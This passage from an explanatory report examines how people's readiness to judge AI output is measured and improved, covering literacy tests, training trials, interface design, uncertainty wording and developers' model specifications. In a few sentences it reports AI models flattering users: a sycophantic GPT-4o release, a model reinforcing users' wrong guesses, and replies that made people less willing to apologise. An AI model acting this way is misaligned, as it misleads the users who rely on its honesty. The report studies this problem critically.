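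Large software projects can meet both conditions, since a hidden defect may cause no trouble for years. Research in fields with no equivalent of a computer-checked proof can also meet them, as can long reports whose readers seldom open the sources. A programmer writing a small tool for her own use is in a better position because she will soon notice if it doesn't work. So is someone who asks for a train time and then checks the departure board.

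Learners have the most to lose from using AI. A student who has AI do her exercises may later lack the knowledge to supervise the same work, though the experiments suggest that how she uses the AI matters. Experts already have this knowledge, and it is uncertain whether using AI erodes it, but it doesn't help them with changes they have no time to read.

How far people fall behind is partly a choice. The number of reviewers at He's company grew by 50%, so the company could have produced 50% more changes and given each one as much human attention as before. Instead, it chose to double each engineer's output and let software do much of the reviewing. That may prove to be a good decision, but the company could not tell from the numbers it tracked.

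## How readiness is measured and raised

The company that He and colleagues studied counted the changes its developers merged and reversed, but it did not know how many defects its reviewers missed. Schools and employers have the same problem when they assess whether people are ready to use AI. They can ask people to rate their own skills, have them judge AI output that contains known errors, or examine records of how people use AI.

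### Questionnaires, tests and records of use

AI literacy questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as "I understand the basic concepts of AI" (used in Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*). A questionnaire costs little and can show who feels too unsure to use AI at all, but it records how skilled people think they are. When Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems with an AI model, those with higher AI literacy scores were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. A school that relied on questionnaires could report progress while its pupils' judgement got worse.

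In a performance test, people judge a set of AI outputs, some with planted errors, and researchers count how many they judge correctly. The difficulty of the questions matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 questions with two possible answers each, designed so that people working alone were often wrong and unsure. If participants already knew the answers, the experiment would reveal little about how they use advice. The experiment compares a helpful, a mixed and an unhelpful assistant, so it can also test whether people notice how good their assistant is.

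Even a well-designed test can overestimate readiness. Participants often suspect that someone has planted errors, and tests usually contain far more errors than everyday work, where errors are easier to miss because they are rare. Participants may also have more time than they would on a busy workday.

Records of real use avoid this artificial setting. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. It uses a list of 24 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of safe and effective AI use, such as giving examples and questioning the model's reasoning. Only 11 of these are visible in a chat, because the other 13, such as being honest about AI's part in a piece of work, happen elsewhere.

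In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, for example. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Polished work may have discouraged them from looking for faults. Anthropic also suggests that they may have tested the work outside the chat, or that accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing a user interface.

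Users who built on Claude's earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not. Anthropic therefore advises people to stay in the conversation, but it acknowledges that the link is only a correlation. Longer conversations give people more chances to question Claude's reasoning. If a user had a 5% chance of doing so in each message, they would do it at least once in about 10% of two-message conversations and 40% of ten-message conversations, so length alone could produce a fourfold difference.

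The index also doesn't record whether Claude was right, so a user can get credit for challenging every correct answer. Silently comparing an answer with a reference book earns no credit. Another Anthropic report, based on over a million conversations, found that experienced users got better results, according to Axios' *America's next class war* (2026). Practice may have helped, but people who got poor results at first may also have given up, leaving the more successful users in the experienced group.

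### Why a test needs right answers too

Suppose a company has its staff judge 50 wrong AI answers and 50 right ones, before and after a training course. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| After, if staff only became more suspicious | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| After, if staff became better judges | 35 | 40 | 75 |

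A test containing only wrong answers would show the same improvement in both cases. It would need to include right answers as well to show that the more suspicious staff gained nothing overall.

Researchers who study misinformation call the ability to tell true claims from false ones discernment. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) measures it by asking people to rate each claim twice from 1 to 5, once for how true it seems (*t*) and once for how fake it seems (*f*). The scores are

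- true claim: (*t* + 6 − *f*) / 2
- false claim: (6 − *t* + *f*) / 2

Someone who believes every claim, giving each the highest rating for truth and the lowest for fakery, scores 5 on the true claims and 1 on the false ones. If half the claims are true, this person averages 3, and so does someone who rejects every claim. If three quarters of the claims were false, the person who rejects everything would average 4 and the person who believes everything would average 2.

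A good score may also stop applying when the AI model changes, because different models make different mistakes. Suppose a user catches 90% of invented references but only 20% of real references that do not support the claim. If 80% of a model's bad references are invented, she will catch 76% of them. If a newer model rarely invents references, and 80% of its bad ones are real but do not support the claim, she will catch only 34%. Her skill has not changed, and the newer model may make fewer mistakes overall, but her old score now overstates the share she catches.

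How well people check AI output can depend as much on the subject as on the model, since a pharmacist who spots a wrong dose may miss a wrong tax rule. Employers should therefore test people on material from their own work, and test them again after a major model update.

### The OECD's test for 15-year-olds

The largest planned test is part of PISA, the international study in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) assesses 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In 2029 PISA will also cover media and AI literacy. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, February 2026) contains the first draft of the plan. The draft combines the two kinds of literacy because AI now generates and selects much of what young people see.

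The draft sets out five competences: using digital media and AI, analysing and evaluating content, creating it, working with others, and acting ethically. An example task gives students a simulated chat tool and a web browser. They read a news page, then search for other pages to help them assess it. The West Midlands officers needed to make a similar check on their football match. The task is more informative than asking students whether they usually check sources.

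The test is still in development. The Australian Council for Educational Research's *Media releases* (2026) announced in April that the OECD had chosen the council to run PISA 2029 in more than 90 countries and economies. The questionnaire experts first met in May, and the OECD scheduled the final draft of the technical standards for its board's October meeting. A field trial will follow in 2028 and the main survey in 2029, according to The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports that the OECD will revise its descriptions of students' progress after a pilot and the field trial.

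By then, students will be using different AI models from those available when experts began writing the framework. Tasks about finding and comparing sources should stay relevant longer than tasks about the quirks of a particular model. A national average also won't show whether an individual student could judge a chatbot's medical advice. Another international study, ICILS, will include AI-related tasks for 13- and 14-year-olds in 2028, according to IEA (2025), which runs the study.

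### What training achieves

Training can increase what people know about AI without improving their decisions. In a randomised study from 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some high-school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, the students adopted about 52% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text did not adopt significantly fewer of these, and they ignored more of the correct suggestions.

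The text therefore seems to have done harm, at least in the short term. A longer course with practice might work better, but these results give schools little reason to think a lesson on how language models work will be enough.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of games that teach players how fake news manipulates them. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart, but made them more likely to call both kinds false. Earlier analyses had often counted lower ratings for fake news as a success without distinguishing better judgement from general suspicion.

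A more recent trial, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), randomly assigned 749 American adults to read one of five briefings before rating claims. People sometimes used what they had learned, but they did not become reliably better judges. Those who read the full briefing named a strategy it taught in 4.1% of their explanations of false claims, compared with 1.3% among people who had no briefing.

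Average discernment did not improve significantly. The full briefing may have helped with unfamiliar claims, where the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.35 points larger. The confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.69, so the true benefit could be close to zero. Participants judged claims rather than answers from a chatbot, which can reply when someone doubts it.

Practice on real tasks may work better than explanation. Khatri and Khanal (2026), in *The AI Pyramid*, recommend that people learn to use AI by solving problems from their own jobs. They cite a 2009 review in which problem-based learning produced better long-term retention and skills than conventional teaching, but worse short-term recall in standard exams. Because the review predates today's chatbots, it does not show that this method helps people catch AI errors. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people with a bonus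 and feedback after every answer rejected far more wrong advice, so it might help for a course to include planted errors with immediate feedback.

A convincing trial would randomly assign people to such a course or to an equally long course on something else. Some weeks later, both groups would judge a mix of right and wrong answers from a model the course had not used. Researchers would then know whether people had learned to judge AI output or just to recognise the course's examples.

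### Interfaces that make people think first

A designer can also change when and how people see an AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose a substitute for an ingredient in a meal, with suggestions from an AI system that was sometimes wrong.

In one design, participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. They could then compare the two and change their minds. In another, the suggestion appeared after a delay, so they had time to think. In a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button, so they had to decide whether they needed help. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with an ordinary display of the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

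But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, though the second group may need more help. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the version that best protects customers from errors.

Later experiments suggest that making advice optional is not enough. Shaw and Nave's participants, like many of Marcoccia and colleagues', could choose whether to see the AI's answer, yet they still deferred to it heavily when it was wrong. Requiring people to ask for advice does little for those who ask every time. But these experiments did not vary how the advice appeared while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show that making it optional has no effect.

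Delays also take up people's time. A 30-second delay on each of 100 answers adds up to 50 minutes, or €25 for someone whose time is worth €30 an hour. If each error costs €2,000, the delays save more than they cost as long as they prevent more than one error in every 8,000 answers. If each error costs only €1 and five of the 100 answers are wrong, the delays cost more than they save even if they prevent all five errors. Designers should therefore reserve delays for answers that could cause serious harm.

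Telling people how sure the AI is can help them direct their checking more precisely. For this to work, the system has to estimate the chance that an answer is right and express it in words, and the user has to respond to those words. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It flags 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones as uncertain. A user who thoroughly checks those 25 answers will find 15 errors. If the chatbot had flagged 25 answers at random, the user would find about five for the same effort.

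In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty with 404 people answering medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubts, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and were more accurate. The effect of impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", was weaker and not statistically significant. Small changes in phrasing can evidently matter, so developers need to test the exact words they plan to use.

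A link helps users check a claim when it leads to the passage that supports it. The system has to find a relevant passage and attach it to the claim, and the user has to open it and compare the two. If the link leads to a home page, the user also has to search for the passage. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, published in 2025, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

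In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose challenging chatbot users by having several AI systems present conflicting arguments, with one acting as devil's advocate, so that the user has to choose between them. The proposal is theoretical, and they do not report a trial of it. Disagreement between models would help only if the user could tell which argument was better. Otherwise, the user might spend more time on the question and still choose the wrong answer.

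### Does it help if the AI asks questions?

An AI system can ask questions that help people work out an answer instead of giving it to them. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* links this idea to Rani and colleagues' study and quotes Valdemar Danry, one of the lead researchers. He says that AI systems that "tell" are more likely to make people dependent, while those that "ask" are better at helping them learn. The study supports this much less strongly than his comment suggests.

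Rani and colleagues followed 67 people over a month. In each session, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants first judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. Everyone used the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o and instructed to persuade them of the right answer. No comparison group used a chatbot that only asked questions.

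With the chatbot's help, people were about 21 percentage points more accurate than before the conversation. Their unaided accuracy on new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. It fell mostly on fake items and hardly changed on real ones. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points over the month, but that could have been due to chance.

The difference matters because a lasting loss of skill should also show at the start of the next session. Rani and colleagues suggest that people may have tired or come to depend on the chatbot during each session, then partly recovered before the next. The study had no control group doing the same task without AI, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the decline. Before the study began, the researchers also removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so the results don't show whether people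 would have caught its mistakes.

Participants' impressions of their progress were unreliable. Over the month, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to believing that it had taught them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole got worse at spotting them.

The evidence about questions comes from a secondary analysis in which Rani and colleagues used an AI model to label what the chatbot did in each conversation, then looked for links with people's accuracy at spotting fake news. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). The second result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested many strategies. About one in twenty such tests will look significant by chance even if no strategy has an effect.

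The direction of causation is also unclear, because guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy before the conversation (0.46). Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned from earlier sessions, but the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Playing devil's advocate correlated with much lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.56). That result comes from only six cases, but it is a reason to test Xu and colleagues' proposal before building it into products.

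MIT Media Lab refers to related work in which systems that asked questions supported people's reasoning better than systems that gave answers. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* includes a chatbot that asks people questions in five steps, and its title suggests that the benefits are unreliable.

Users may not choose the style of AI help that benefits them most. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways an AI might help people judge claims, including step-by-step explanation and questions about missing evidence. Participants most liked a style that drew their attention to plausible but tangential context, but they performed best with a different one. Working through questions also takes longer than reading an answer. A student who wants to learn may accept the delay, but someone who needs a fact quickly probably will not.

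### What developers want their models to do

People could judge a model's answers more easily if the answers expressed the right amount of confidence, made clear when the model lacked information, and corrected users' mistakes. Developers have published documents that set out these aims, and they use them to train their models and decide how the models should behave.

In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking puts admitting ignorance above being wrong, unlike the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. OpenAI also writes that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

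Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks whether people would approve of their reliance on Claude if they thought about it. Someone who wants a working program may not care to learn programming, for example, while a student might. Anthropic wants Claude to support lonely users while also caring about their other sources of support.

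These documents describe intended behaviour, and actual behaviour can be quite different. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 included a rule against sycophancy, but two months later the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle to show that a later model could still reinforce people's wrong guesses.

It is easier to measure whether a model admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, but not whether it would have warned a user that it was guessing. A developer could test calibration directly by collecting the answers a model describes as "probably" right and counting how many are correct. If the share is 95% in history and 50% in law, users cannot learn what "probably" means.

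Measuring dependence takes longer, because it does not show in a single conversation. A developer could randomly assign users to different versions of a model and, a few months later, test what they can do alone and ask how often they consult other people. Sceptics may reasonably doubt that a company will choose a version that people use less, but publishing the results would at least let outsiders see which version it chose.

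### Testing a model's psychological competence

Most tests of AI models score the answer but don't measure its effect on the reader. An accurate reply can still make someone more certain of a one-sided story. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that developers also assess how a conversation affects the user's thinking, feelings and decisions.

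Their proposal covers five areas. A competent system would recognise the user's situation, respond suitably to emotion, avoid signalling more authority than it deserves, support the user's own decision and adapt to people who may be more vulnerable, such as children. In one example, a user believes that someone has acted maliciously towards them. A poor system would accept the user's account and recommend a confrontation, while a better one would acknowledge the feeling, mention other explanations and leave the decision to the user.

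Economides and colleagues suggest three kinds of assessment. Before a system is released, another AI model could rate its replies to test scenarios. Once people are using the system, human experts could rate the conversations. Over longer periods, psychological questionnaires and tests could track changes in people's confidence and the quality of their decisions.

The paper presents a concept, not a finished test, and contains no data. It acknowledges that ratings cannot replace studies of real users. An AI judge might rate a reply higher for sounding thoughtful even if it leaves people no wiser, so researchers would need to check whether higher-rated replies lead to better decisions. The proposal also involves value judgements. Most people would agree that a chatbot should not make someone more confident in a false belief, but they may disagree about how strongly it should question a plan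 to leave a marriage.

Even so, the idea addresses a gap in the Human Readiness Level scale, which covers whether people can use a system. A user who finds a chatbot easy and pleasant to use may still come away with worse judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise, so satisfaction surveys would have favoured the more harmful replies.

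### Who should do the work of judging?

Some people argue that users must learn to judge AI because no developer can do it for them. Khatri and Khanal want everyone who works with AI to be able to recognise when its output needs questioning. Piacentini reports in *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age* that Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, wants to "equip every young person with strong media and AI literacy".

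The best argument for this view is that some errors depend on facts only the user has. A chatbot might correctly describe the usual notice period for tenants, but only the tenant can see that his contract sets a different one. People will also see AI output from many companies, including some that take little care, so better behaviour by one developer cannot protect them from the others.

Others reply that a product is not ready for the public if people need expert knowledge to use it safely. People who buy a kettle do not have to inspect its wiring, and patients cannot be expected to learn medicine before they ask about a headache. Xu, Shen and colleagues blame interfaces that discourage people from thinking by delivering smooth, finished conclusions. Giving 100 million users a ten-hour course would take a billion hours, or about 500,000 working years, and the experiments so far give little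 reason to think a general course would help people judge unfamiliar subjects.

Those who favour training can answer that a chatbot, unlike a kettle, has thousands of purposes. If developers had to withhold a product until no user needed expert knowledge to catch its mistakes, they would also withhold it from people it already helps. The public also uses books, search engines and human advisers that make mistakes. Learning to check sources is worth the time because people can use that skill on every product and on newspapers.

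The strongest counterargument is that a developer can make a product ready for a particular use without making it perfect. The developer can have the model decline questions it often gets wrong, or limit a medical version to trained staff. A developer that encourages the public to ask about symptoms should first show that ordinary people do better with the chatbot than without it. Bean and colleagues' trial shows that such a test is feasible, and the models they studied would have failed it.

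Education researchers debated a similar question at a meeting in June 2025. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, report that participants leaned towards both making AI easier to understand where possible and preparing people for systems they cannot fully understand. That is sensible, but it can leave developers and users each waiting for the other to act. A clearer division would make developers responsible for errors that ordinary users could not reasonably catch, and users responsible for telling the system about relevant circumstances and checking what they easily can.

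That division still leaves hard cases, such as when a developer argues that a warning was enough and a user says that nobody reads warnings. If most ordinary users in a trial notice the warning and avoid the error, it is fair to expect others to do the same. Otherwise, the developer should change the product.
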